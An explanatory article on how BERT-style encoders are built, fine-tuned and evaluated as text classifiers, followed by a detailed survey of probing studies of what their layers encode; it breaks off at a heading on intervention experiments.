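# Fine-tuned BERT-style text classifiers: what interpretability studies show and how reliable the classifiers are

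## How a BERT-style classifier is built and tested

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative, toxic or harmless, or one to five stars. Since 2018, a common way to build one has been to start from an encoder, a neural network that turns a whole text into vectors, and adjust it on labelled examples. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder that the family is named after. The name stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers.

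Building a BERT-style classifier takes two stages. In pre-training, the developers train the encoder on a large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, anyone with a labelled dataset can add a small output layer and train the whole network a little further. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training, which explains much of BERT's success. Devlin and colleagues needed four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips to pre-train the smaller of their two models, but any of the fine-tuning results in their paper can be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

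### From text to vectors

A restaurant review might read, "The soup was cold, but the staff were lovely." The tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. Every word here is common enough to have its own entry, so the review becomes eleven tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. The tokenizer would split a rarer word such as "flightless" into "flight" and "less". It also adds a special classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator at the end, bringing the review to thirteen tokens.

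Each token then gets an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller model, BERT-base. It is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the text and one for the segment it belongs to (some tasks use a pair of texts). BERT has only 512 position vectors, so longer documents have to be cut.

The embeddings pass through twelve layers, and the main operation in each is self-attention, which lets information move between tokens. A layer of BERT-base has twelve attention heads working side by side. For each token i, a head multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then computes a weight for every pair of tokens,

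aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of a query, here 64. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. If the weight from "cold" to "soup" is large, the new vector for "cold" takes in a good deal of what the value vector for "soup" holds. (Whether such weights explain a prediction is a separate dispute.) The layer combines the twelve outputs, runs each token's result through a small feed-forward network, adds the layer's input back in and rescales.

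In an encoder, every token attends to tokens on both sides. A decoder, the design behind GPT and today's chatbots, lets each token attend only to those on its left, because it is built to produce the next word.

### Pre-training

BERT's main pre-training task is filling in blanks. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network assigns a probability to every vocabulary entry at each picked position. Words such as "cold", "hot" and "delicious" might all fit the same blank, and training raises the probability of the original word. A special mask token replaces 80% of the picked tokens, a random token replaces another 10%, and the last 10% stay unchanged. The program uses this mixture because the mask token never occurs in fine-tuning, so a network trained only on masked positions would later receive a different kind of input.

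In a second task, BERT predicted whether one passage followed another or came from elsewhere in the corpus. Both tasks used 3.3 billion words of text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, and training covered this text about forty times.

The benefit of two-sided attention depends on the task. When Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version on the same data, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.5% at recognising paraphrases, but only from 92.6% to 92.1% at classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews.

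### One review through a five-star classifier

After the last layer, the vector at the CLS position serves as a summary of the text. Call it h. Before fine-tuning it is a poor summary, as Devlin and colleagues note, since pre-training used it only for the next-passage task. The classification head multiplies h by a matrix W with one row per label, adds a vector b, and turns the resulting five scores into probabilities:

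p = softmax(Wh + b), where softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Devlin and colleagues leave out the offsets b, which makes little difference. For ratings of one to five stars, the head has 5 × 768 weights and 5 offsets, or 3,845 parameters, compared with 110 million in the encoder. The head is the only part that isn't pretrained.

Suppose that, partway through training, the scores for one to five stars are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 0. The softmax turns them into 3%, 8%, 22%, 59% and 8%, so the classifier predicts four stars, but the customer gave three. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which here is −ln 0.22, or about 1.52. If the classifier had put 90% on three stars, the loss would have been 0.11. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. With 22% on three stars, it would be the same whether the 59% were on one star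 or four, so the ordinary loss doesn't take the order of the stars into account.

Training now works backwards. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. That gives (0.03, 0.08, −0.78, 0.59, 0.08): push the three-star score up, the four-star score down, and leave the rest nearly alone. Multiplying these five numbers by h gives the change due to W. Multiplying them by the transpose of W gives the change wanted in h itself, and the chain rule carries that back through all twelve layers to the embeddings. Every weight then takes a small step against its own derivative, θ ← θ − η·∂L/∂θ, averaged over a batch of reviews. (The Adam optimiser, which Devlin and colleagues used, also rescales each weight's step.)

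Fine-tuning makes few updates to the model, and each is small. Devlin and colleagues recommend a learning rate η between 0.00002 and 0.00005, batches of 16 or 32 texts, and two to four passes over the data. With 10,000 reviews, batches of 32 and three passes, fine-tuning takes about 940 updates, compared with a million in pre-training.

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, though perhaps not by much. Devlin and colleagues also tried freezing BERT and training a separate network on its vectors to find names in news text. The best frozen version scored 96.1, compared with 96.4 for full fine-tuning, so most of what the task required was already in the vectors.

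### Accuracy, F1 and the held-out test

Developers split their labelled data before training. They train the classifier on the largest part, use a development set to choose settings such as the learning rate, and leave a test set unused until the end. Accuracy is the share of test texts the classifier labels correctly.

Accuracy misleads when one label is rare. If 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic, a program that calls everything harmless is 95% accurate and useless. F1 repairs this for a chosen label by combining precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags):

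F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The useless program gets an F1 of 0. A classifier that flags 60 comments, 40 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73. Its accuracy is 97%, barely above the useless program's. With many labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and take the unweighted average, called macro-F1.

The training and test texts usually come from the same website and the same years, and the same annotators label both. A high score is therefore good evidence that the classifier will do well on similar texts, but weak evidence of how it classifies them. Suppose most reviews on the website that mention a certain delivery app give one star. A classifier could label most of these reviews correctly, in both the training and test sets, by relying on either the app's name or the complaints. Features like the app's name are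 called shortcuts. Any two classifiers that give the test texts the same labels get the same score, even if they compute those labels differently and disagree on many other texts.

Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed over 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology*. They described experiments by Allyson Ettinger in which BERT's predictions of missing words stayed the same after she shuffled the word order, cut sentences short or removed subjects and objects. They reasoned that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or it does not need syntax for its tasks, and they thought the second more likely.

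### The family of encoders

Most comparisons between encoders use GLUE, a set of nine English tasks on sentences and sentence pairs. GLUE is an imperfect measure because models passed the human score long ago and, according to *NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), its datasets are small and its labels sometimes ambiguous. Unless another source is given, the GLUE averages below come from the comparison in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024).

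BERT came in two sizes, base (12 layers, 110 million parameters) and large (24 layers, 340 million). It beat the best earlier systems on every GLUE task that Devlin and colleagues reported, and BERT-base averaged 84.7.

RoBERTa (2019) kept BERT's architecture but was trained on about ten times as much text, without the next-passage task. Devlin and colleagues had found that task useful, but RoBERTa did no worse without it, and most later encoders have left it out. The base model averages 86.4.

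DistilBERT (2019) is a smaller version of BERT with 66 million parameters. Its developers made it by distillation, which is training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports a GLUE score of 81.5 for DistilBERT, three points below its score for BERT-base.

DeBERTa (2020) keeps a token's content and its position in separate vectors and adds up three attention scores: content with content, content with position, and position with content. Version 3 (2021) also changed the pre-training task, so that a small network fills the blanks with plausible words and the encoder has to identify which tokens are replacements. DeBERTaV3 averages 88.1 at base size and 91.4 at large size, which is still the highest large-size score in Warner and colleagues' table. However, it runs at well under half of BERT's speed. It also does badly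 at some other tasks. After the same short training for text similarity and search, Le Breton and colleagues got an average of 27 from DeBERTaV3-large on a broad embedding benchmark and 49 from BERT-large.

Encoder pre-training then changed little for some years, while decoders grew much larger. ModernBERT, which Warner and colleagues released in December 2024, applied improvements from decoders to encoders. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, including program code, and accepts 8,192 tokens at once, sixteen times BERT's limit. It replaces BERT's per-position vectors with rotary embeddings, which make the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. To save computation on long documents, only every third layer attends to the whole text, and the others attend within a 128-token window. ModernBERT-base averages 88.4 on GLUE.

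NeoBERT (February 2025) has 250 million parameters in 28 narrow layers and accepts up to 4,096 tokens. Le Breton and colleagues developed it from a model close to BERT, fully training ten successive versions to measure the effect of each change. The largest gain on GLUE, 3.6%, came from replacing BERT's corpus with much larger and more varied web text. The next largest, 2.9%, came from doubling the model's size. Some popular changes to the tokenizer and the optimiser lowered scores. Single-language models have since adopted NeoBERT's design, including the Hebrew encoder in *NeoDictaBERT* (2025).

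In *EuroBERT*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained encoders of 210 million to 2.1 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens in 15 languages, again with an input limit of 8,192 tokens. They also tested eight multilingual encoders, old and new, on classifying a set of Amazon reviews. All eight scored between 61.1% and 63.6% accuracy, although the largest was nearly seventeen times the size of the smallest.

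Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained mmBERT, which uses ModernBERT's architecture, on 3 trillion tokens in 1,833 languages. They added most of the languages only for the last 100 billion tokens. mmBERT scores three points higher than XLM-R, the 2019 multilingual version of RoBERTa, on English GLUE, but slightly lower on the classification part of a multilingual benchmark (53.6 versus 54.5).

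Weller and colleagues trained Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders, to settle an old argument over how the two compare. The models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair shares the same public data and training recipe, and differs only in the direction of attention and the training objective. The encoders did better at classification and search, and the decoders at generating text. Further training did not close the gap. After an extra round of masked-word training, a decoder of 1 billion parameters still did worse than an encoder of 400 million at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

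### Where such classifiers are still in use

BERT-base alone had 90 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025, according to Weller and colleagues. Download counts don't measure how many copies are used for classification, and search is probably the larger use. Still, Marone and colleagues described encoders in September 2025 as the predominant models for classification and retrieval where speed matters. Le Breton and colleagues list toxicity detection among the tasks that depend on them. Some encoders work alongside large language models. Warner and colleagues mention using them to screen prompts for toxic content before a chatbot answers and to route queries to the right tool.

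The reasons for using encoders are practical. On one consumer graphics card, Warner and colleagues measured BERT-base at about 180,000 tokens per second, enough to process a million 512-token reviews in about 47 minutes. ModernBERT-base is a little slower on texts of exactly 512 tokens, at 148,000 tokens per second. When lengths vary, it is much faster, at 147,000 against BERT-base's 90,000, because it doesn't process filler tokens. A model of this size can also run on the owner's own machine, so private text need not go to an outside company. These advantages hold even if other models give better answers, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge that larger decoders were taking the top leaderboard places that encoders used to hold.

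### Kinds of evidence

A test score does not show what a classifier relies on, and no single method is enough to find out. Rogers and colleagues quote a warning from researchers who looked for grammar inside BERT: "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". Each method in the table is used to answer a different question.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
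|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a small model to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a layer's vectors | Can the property be recovered from that layer? |
| Intervention | Change the vectors and run the rest of the classifier | Does the output depend on the property? |
| Tests of explanations | Score each input word for importance, then delete or alter words to check the scores | Does the explanation match the computation? |
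| Error analysis | Sort the mistakes on an ordinary test by label | Which labels does the classifier confuse? |
| Hand-built tests | Write texts that isolate one ability, such as handling negation | Does the classifier have that ability? |
| Manipulated training data | Plant or remove a cue before training | Does training on such data produce reliance on the cue? |
| Shifted data | Test on other sources, groups or years | How far does the original score carry over? |
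| Adversarial search | Look for small edits that change the label | How easily can someone fool the classifier? |
| Audits | Examine a system already in use | How does it treat the people whose texts it labels? |

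## Probing experiments: which linguistic properties can be read from the layers

In a probing experiment, researchers freeze the encoder and train a small model, called a probe, to predict a property such as part of speech from the encoder's vectors. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors must contain information that correlates with the property. Early attempts to explain how BERT works internally relied heavily on this method.

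Most probing studies take the encoder as pre-training left it. They describe the material that fine-tuning starts from, so they can't show what a finished sentiment or toxicity classifier does with it. (Researchers study that with probes on fine-tuned models and with interventions such as amnesic probing, which removes a property from the vectors and checks whether the output changes.)

### Edge probing and the order of the layers

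Older language software often ran as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next used the tags to parse the sentence, and later programs handled tasks such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether the same kinds of information become readable in the same order in BERT, from its earlier layers to its later ones.

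Edge probing turns every task into labelling one or two spans of text. For the review "The soup was cold, but the staff were lovely," a probe for grammatical links gets only the vectors for "soup" and "cold" and has to identify "soup" as the subject of "cold". Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through the encoder's attention.

Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks. Three are syntactic: parts of speech, constituents (phrases such as noun phrases) and dependencies (grammatical links between words). The other five are entity types, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), proto-roles (properties of a participant, such as whether it acts on purpose or is destroyed) and the relation in meaning between two nouns.

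A probe can draw on every layer at once. Its input for token i is a weighted sum,

hᵢ = γ · Σₗ sₗ hᵢ,ₗ,

where hᵢ,ₗ is the token's vector at layer l, the weights sₗ are positive and add up to 1, and γ is an overall scale. Layer 0 is the token's embedding before any attention. The probe learns γ and the weights during training, separately for each task. The average layer under these weights, Σₗ l·sₗ, is the task's centre of gravity.

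The other measure is a cumulative score. Tenney and colleagues trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. The gain from layer l is Δₗ = Score(l) − Score(l − 1). The "expected layer" is the average of the layers from 1 up, weighted by their gains, or Σ l·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ. For example, if the scores for layers 0 to 3 are 80, 90, 94 and 95, the gains are 10, 4 and 1, and the expected layer is (10 + 8 + 3) / 15 = 1.4.

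Both measures gave the same order in the 24-layer BERT-large: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. BERT-base had the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth. The weights for syntactic tasks tended to concentrate on a few layers. For proto-roles and noun relations, the weights were close to even, so it makes little sense to assign those properties to particular layers.

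The measures pointed to different depths, however. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases, which a probe can predict from shallow statistics. Hard cases need higher layers, and the largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layer that improved the score. In the example above, a probe could get most of its gain from layer 1 and still have most of its weight on layer 3.

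Probing datasets can contain many easy cases. In one dataset, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already right at layer 0, where a token's vector holds no information about its neighbours. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the finding that BERT handles parts of speech "early" partly reflects English vocabulary.

The order is also only an average. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the correct entity type became readable after the semantic role. Probes with access to only the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Probes with access to more layers identified it as the thing being "smoked", and then labelled it as an organisation, the sports team. Because each label comes from a separately trained probe, the example shows the depth at which the right label becomes readable. It can't establish that the model revised an earlier decision, which is how Tenney and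 colleagues describe it.

Tenney and colleagues warn, in a passage Rogers and colleagues quote, that finding a pattern does not reveal how the model uses it. They add that a pattern may be present even when a probe fails to find it.

### Trees as distances

Edge probing deals with one or two spans at a time. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's structural probe, also from 2019, tests whether the geometry of the vectors matches a whole parse tree. In the dependency tree of "The soup was cold", "soup" and "was" attach to "cold", and "the" attaches to "soup". "Soup" is therefore one step along the tree from "cold" but two from its neighbour "was".

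The probe consists of a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, which defines a squared distance between two words:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

Training adjusts B until these squared distances are as close as possible to the number of steps between words in the trees. To recover a tree for a new sentence, the researchers link all the words so that the total distance is as small as possible, then count how many links match the linguists' parse. Since B can only stretch, rotate and flatten the space, the vectors must encode the tree fairly directly.

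*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding as a high correlation between the vectors' structure and the syntax tree. It also cites two later studies that used the same probe on specially built sentences. These studies confirmed that BERT encodes some syntax, but found the syntax difficult to separate from meaning and from how close words are in the sentence.

English words often attach grammatically to a neighbour, and even a network with random weights mixes each word's vector with those around it. A tree probe can therefore do fairly well on a network that has learned nothing about grammar, so Hewitt and Manning included an untrained network among their baselines.

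### Does the probe or the encoder do the work?

A probe is itself a learner. If the vectors identify each word, a large enough probe could learn the usual tag of every word and score well even if the encoder had no representation of parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this. They kept the words and the set of 45 tags, but gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence. "Soup" might always count as a past-tense verb. No encoder has learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call this a control task and define

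selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The real dependency task is to pick the word that a given word attaches to. The control task randomly assigns each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word.

The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 encoder with recurrent layers instead of attention, and a standard collection of parsed English. A linear probe is one matrix followed by a softmax, like a classification head. The bilinear probe is its counterpart for pairs of words. The multilayer probes add one or two hidden layers, which have 1,000 units unless the table lists another number.

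| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependencies, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

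(The paper's text gives selectivities of 16.7 and 1.3 for the bilinear and two-layer dependency probes. Its table lists those numbers under a different setting, with dropout, so the figures here follow the table.)

For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point but gives the probe much more capacity to memorise. Cutting that layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by the same tenth of a point and nearly quadruples selectivity. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, made hardly any difference. Choosing a probe is harder for dependencies, because the multilayer probes are clearly more accurate than the bilinear one, but the probe with one hidden layer does better on a control task with randomly assigned attachment rules than on real dependencies. Hewitt and Liang think that some syntactic information is present in a form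 that a bilinear probe can't extract.

The probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe seldom did. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the multilayer probe detected separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, then combined them. If they are right, a distinction found with a strong probe can come partly from the probe itself.

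Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's trained word vectors through untrained recurrent layers. A linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first recurrent layer and 96.6% on its second, so training added less than one point. The dependency scores are better evidence that the trained layers learned syntax, since the bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained layers and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

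Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than the second, but its selectivity is lower (26.0 against 31.4). This may be because the first layer is closer to the input, which makes it easier for a probe to identify individual words and predict their tags from that.

These numbers are all for ELMo and don't measure how selective the probes on BERT were. They are still a reason for caution, because edge probing originally used a multilayer probe, the kind that memorised so well here.

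Selectivity subtracts the control score on the assumption that a probe that can memorise random tags also relies on memory in the real task. That assumption may be wrong, because real tags follow regularities that a probe could learn well before it has memorised the vocabulary. Low selectivity would then reflect only a capacity that the probe never used. Selectivity is also higher for vectors in which single words are hard to recognise, whether or not those vectors represent grammar any better.

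### Description length and an objection from information theory

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020 to measure how much effort a probe needs, as well as how accurate it ends up. Imagine that two people both have the encoder's vectors, and one has to send the other all the correct tags in as few bits as possible. They divide the text into blocks. The sender transmits the first block with a plain code, and both train the same probe on it. They use the probe's predictions to compress the second block, retrain on both blocks, and continue. With K possible tags and t₁ words in the first block, the total length is

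L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(tags of the next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks).

Minimum description length probing measures how many bits it takes to encode the correct tags using the probe's predictions. With 45 tags, each word in the first block takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, because the probe has not yet been trained. Once the probe assigns 95% probability to the right tag, a word takes only 0.07 bits. A probe that finds a simple rule soon reaches this stage, while one that has to memorise the vocabulary word by word needs more bits per word for much longer, even if both eventually reach 97% accuracy.

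Hewitt and Liang's results partly support the idea. When they trained probes on about a tenth or a hundredth of their 39,832 sentences, selectivity on parts of speech rose with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. On dependencies, the smaller training sets significantly lowered accuracy on the real task too.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection in the same year, to the common claim that an encoder "contains information" about syntax. Write S for a sentence, T for its tags and E(S) for the vectors that the encoder computes. An encoder only processes its input, and processing cannot add information about anything:

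I(T; E(S)) ≤ I(T; S),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. If no two sentences get identical vectors, nothing has been lost either, and the two sides are equal. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text does. The same holds for an untrained network, provided it keeps sentences apart. On this view a weak probe only gives a poorer estimate of a fixed quantity, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. That is nearly the opposite of Hewitt and Liang's advice.

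Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve all the information in the input. Layers differ in how easily a simple model can extract a property. For classifiers, this is more useful to know than whether the information is present, because a classification head is a single matrix. But how easily a property can be extracted depends on the kind of probe and the amount of training data, so a probing score reflects both of these as well as the encoder.

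### The dispute over the pipeline

Probing results depend on the labels as well as the probe. Linguists have several schemes for labelling semantic roles, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, tested whether the choice of scheme changes the result. In "John gave Mary a book", all the schemes mark John, Mary and the book as participants in the giving. PropBank numbers the roles, VerbNet gives them names such as Agent and Beneficiary, and FrameNet has separate roles, such as Buyer and Seller, for each type of situation. The study's English data had 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet labels and 189 FrameNet labels.

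Kuznetsov and Gurevych used English and German sentences annotated under all three schemes. They probed multilingual BERT with a simpler probe than Tenney and colleagues had used, and gave the verb and the participant separate layer-mixing weights. For the participant, the probes mostly used the same layers as the dependency probes. For the verb, English PropBank probes also used those layers, while VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower layers, where word identity is easiest to read. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet both assign roles according to groups of similar verbs.

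Results for German PropBank resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Its labels came from a corpus first annotated for FrameNet, and the conversion kept the numbering consistent within each type of situation. So probing the same encoder for the same property can point to different layers depending on how the labels were built. The broad order still held, with basic properties of words appearing in early layers and judgments of whether one sentence follows from another drawing on deeper ones.

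Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn challenged the pipeline account in 2022. According to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026), the main objection was the familiar one that nobody could tell whether the probe had simply learned the property. The 2026 paper tries to defend the pipeline account without using a probe.

Liu and colleagues study the lengths of token vectors, which most work on the vectors' geometry ignores. They compute the cosine of the angle between one token's vector u and every vector in the text, then fit a straight line that predicts the vectors' lengths from those cosines. If the line fits well, they call u a magnet. The magnet is repelling if the vectors pointing in its direction are short and attracting if they are long. The R² of the fit measures the magnet's strength.

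Researchers looked for magnets in 100 English paragraphs in BERT and four decoders. In the early layers, function words such as "the" and "was" were mostly repelling. The correlation between a token's magnet score and its being a content word reached 0.8 and declined in deeper layers. This method uses no trained probe, so it avoids the objection that a probe may learn a property itself instead of reading it from the layers. But the split between function words and content words is a small part of grammar, and function words are also the most frequent words in English, so the correlation could reflect frequency instead of grammar.

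To test whether magnets affect accuracy, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately for part-of-speech tagging and sentiment. They replaced the strong magnets (R² above 0.5) at one layer with vectors of zeros, choosing repelling magnets in layers 1 to 3 and attracting magnets in layers 10 to 12. As a baseline, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

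| Layer | Tagging, magnets zeroed | Tagging, random tokens zeroed | Sentiment, magnets zeroed | Sentiment, random tokens zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 |
| 12 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 90.4 |

The paper's abstract reports that tagging accuracy drops from 91% to below 10% while semantic tasks are spared. The drop below 10% happens only at layer 1, where sentiment accuracy also falls to 61%, with chance at about 50%. Layer 2 supports the claim better. Zeroing magnets there lowers tagging accuracy by 67 points more than zeroing random tokens does, but lowers sentiment accuracy by only 3 points more. The comparison with random tokens rules out the possibility that tagging fails only because of the number of tokens lost.

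The results for the late layers are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues give the unmodified accuracy as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, yet the tagger scores 94.9% after zeroing. The two unmodified figures are most likely swapped. If so, zeroing had no effect on tagging at layers 10 and 11, whether it was applied to magnets or random tokens. This may be because the tagging model had few or no strong attracting magnets in those layers, so there was almost nothing to zero.

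The sentiment result at layer 12 has another likely cause. A BERT-style classifier normally uses only the CLS vector after the last layer, so zeroing any other token there cannot change its output. The fall to 69.6% would therefore have to come from texts in which CLS itself was one of the magnets, which is possible because Liu and colleagues include special tokens as potential magnets. Zeroing CLS removes the classifier's only input, which would hurt performance on any task.

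Replacing vectors with zeros is a crude test because it removes the token's identity and position along with its magnetism, and it gives the next layer an input unlike anything in training. Changing a vector's length while keeping its direction would test the hypothesis more directly. A better baseline would also zero function words that are not magnets, since random tokens include many content words.

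Liu and colleagues recognize this difficulty for question answering, where they decided against zeroing the answer words because a model can't give an answer that is missing from its input. The same difficulty affects their sentiment experiment. In their example, the attracting magnets are words such as "stunning" and "compelling", and a review without those words is harder to classify regardless of the geometry.

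Several methods show that simple properties of words become readable in earlier layers than relations between sentences or distant words. None of them shows that a layer builds on the finished result of an earlier stage, as the stages of the old software pipeline did.

### Newer encoders

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including BERT and DeBERTaV3-large, for a word's lexeme (the dictionary word, which "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (the grammatical form, which "walked" and "jumped" share). They trained a separate probe on each layer, whereas Tenney and colleagues' cumulative probes always included the lower layers and so could show information appearing but not whether it weakened in higher layers.

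In English, linear probes identified the lexeme 80% to 100% of the time in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth, most steeply in the encoders. Accuracy for inflection stayed near 90% to 100% in every layer. Selectivity was 40 to 60 points for inflection and close to zero for the lexeme. Li and Subramani conclude that the high lexeme accuracy in the first layers comes mainly from surface correlations.

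However, the control task may not be a fair comparison for lexemes. It gives each word form a fixed label, and a word form nearly always has the same lexeme. Both tasks therefore require almost the same memorisation, so the difference in accuracy between them is bound to be small. Li and Subramani point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections, and that rare words cause many of the errors, so the fall in lexeme accuracy may partly reflect a harder task. Still, inflection stays readable in layers where the word itself has become hard to identify, which makes it unlikely that the probes are only looking up each word's usual form.

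In another experiment, the researchers tried to change a word's inflection by adding the average difference between, say, past-tense and "-ing" forms to its vector. This usually changed the trained probe's answer, although in DeBERTaV3-large it suddenly became less effective about three quarters of the way up the layers. The researchers did not check whether the model's own output changed.

Recent studies tend to include baselines in their design. Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026), in *'Layer su Layer'*, tested whether probes can distinguish Italian phrases that follow the pattern of "layer upon layer" from similar-looking word sequences. They used an Italian BERT, multilingual BERT, an Italian RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-R. For every layer, they trained a linear probe, a control probe with random labels and a probe on static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every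 sentence.

The control probe stayed near chance, so memorising words did not help. However, the static vectors did well, and the encoders beat them only in the middle and late layers. Given this baseline, the good scores from the early layers are not evidence that those layers encode the construction, because fixed word vectors could account for them.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) includes ModernBERT but studies its vector for a whole sentence, not its individual layers. All the sentences follow one template, as in "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Linear probes recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. Since the same occupations serve as subjects and objects, the vector must encode who does what, not just which words appear.

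Zhang and McCoy also propose a formula for how it does so. Each word has a vector f and each role, such as subject, has a vector r. The sentence vector is then approximately

h ≈ W · vec(Σ f ⊗ r) + b,

where f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r, vec turns the table into a single list, and W and b are learned. "Actor" as subject and "actor" as object give different tables, so swapping them changes the sum. The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variance in ModernBERT's sentence vectors. Probes that Zhang and McCoy calculated from the formula were about as accurate as the ones they trained in the ordinary way.

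In the template, the subject is always the second word and the object always the last, so what appears to be information about the subject might only be information about the second word. Passive sentences such as "the chef will be seen by the actor" would distinguish the two, but Zhang and McCoy used passives only in their experiments on decoders.

### Turning the probe around

Probing scores for different properties are not comparable. Shen and colleagues used the vectors of a speech model to identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, so these figures don't show which property accounts for more of the vectors. A probe can also predict one property through another, such as a word's grammatical properties through the word's identity.

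Their remedy is to run the prediction backwards. An encoding probe takes a list of known features and tries to reconstruct the encoder's vectors by linear regression. The measure of error is the unexplained variance,

UV = 1 − R²,

which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction. Shen and colleagues fit the probe with all the features, remove one group, fit it again and record how far the error rises. If grammar were readable only because it goes along with particular words, removing the grammatical features while keeping the words would make no difference.

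The two kinds of probe can give very different results, because a property can be readable from a layer while making up only a tiny part of what the layer represents. In a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers with some success, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing those layers, which were nearly all about the speaker.

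For BERT-base, Shen and colleagues compared static word vectors with a group of syntactic features, using about 180,000 tokens from transcribed audiobooks. Removing the word vectors raised the error more than removing the syntactic features, but both removals raised it, so the syntactic features explain something that the word vectors do not.

How much of that is grammar remains uncertain. The syntactic group includes the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, as well as parts of speech, dependency labels and tree depth. BERT adds a position vector to every token at the input, so part of the apparent contribution of syntax may be word order. The ranking of words above syntax is also tentative. Shen and colleagues caution that a group's contribution depends on how many features it has and how rich they are, and a word vector is much richer than a handful of grammatical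 labels.

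## Intervention experiments: whether a classifier uses what its layers encode

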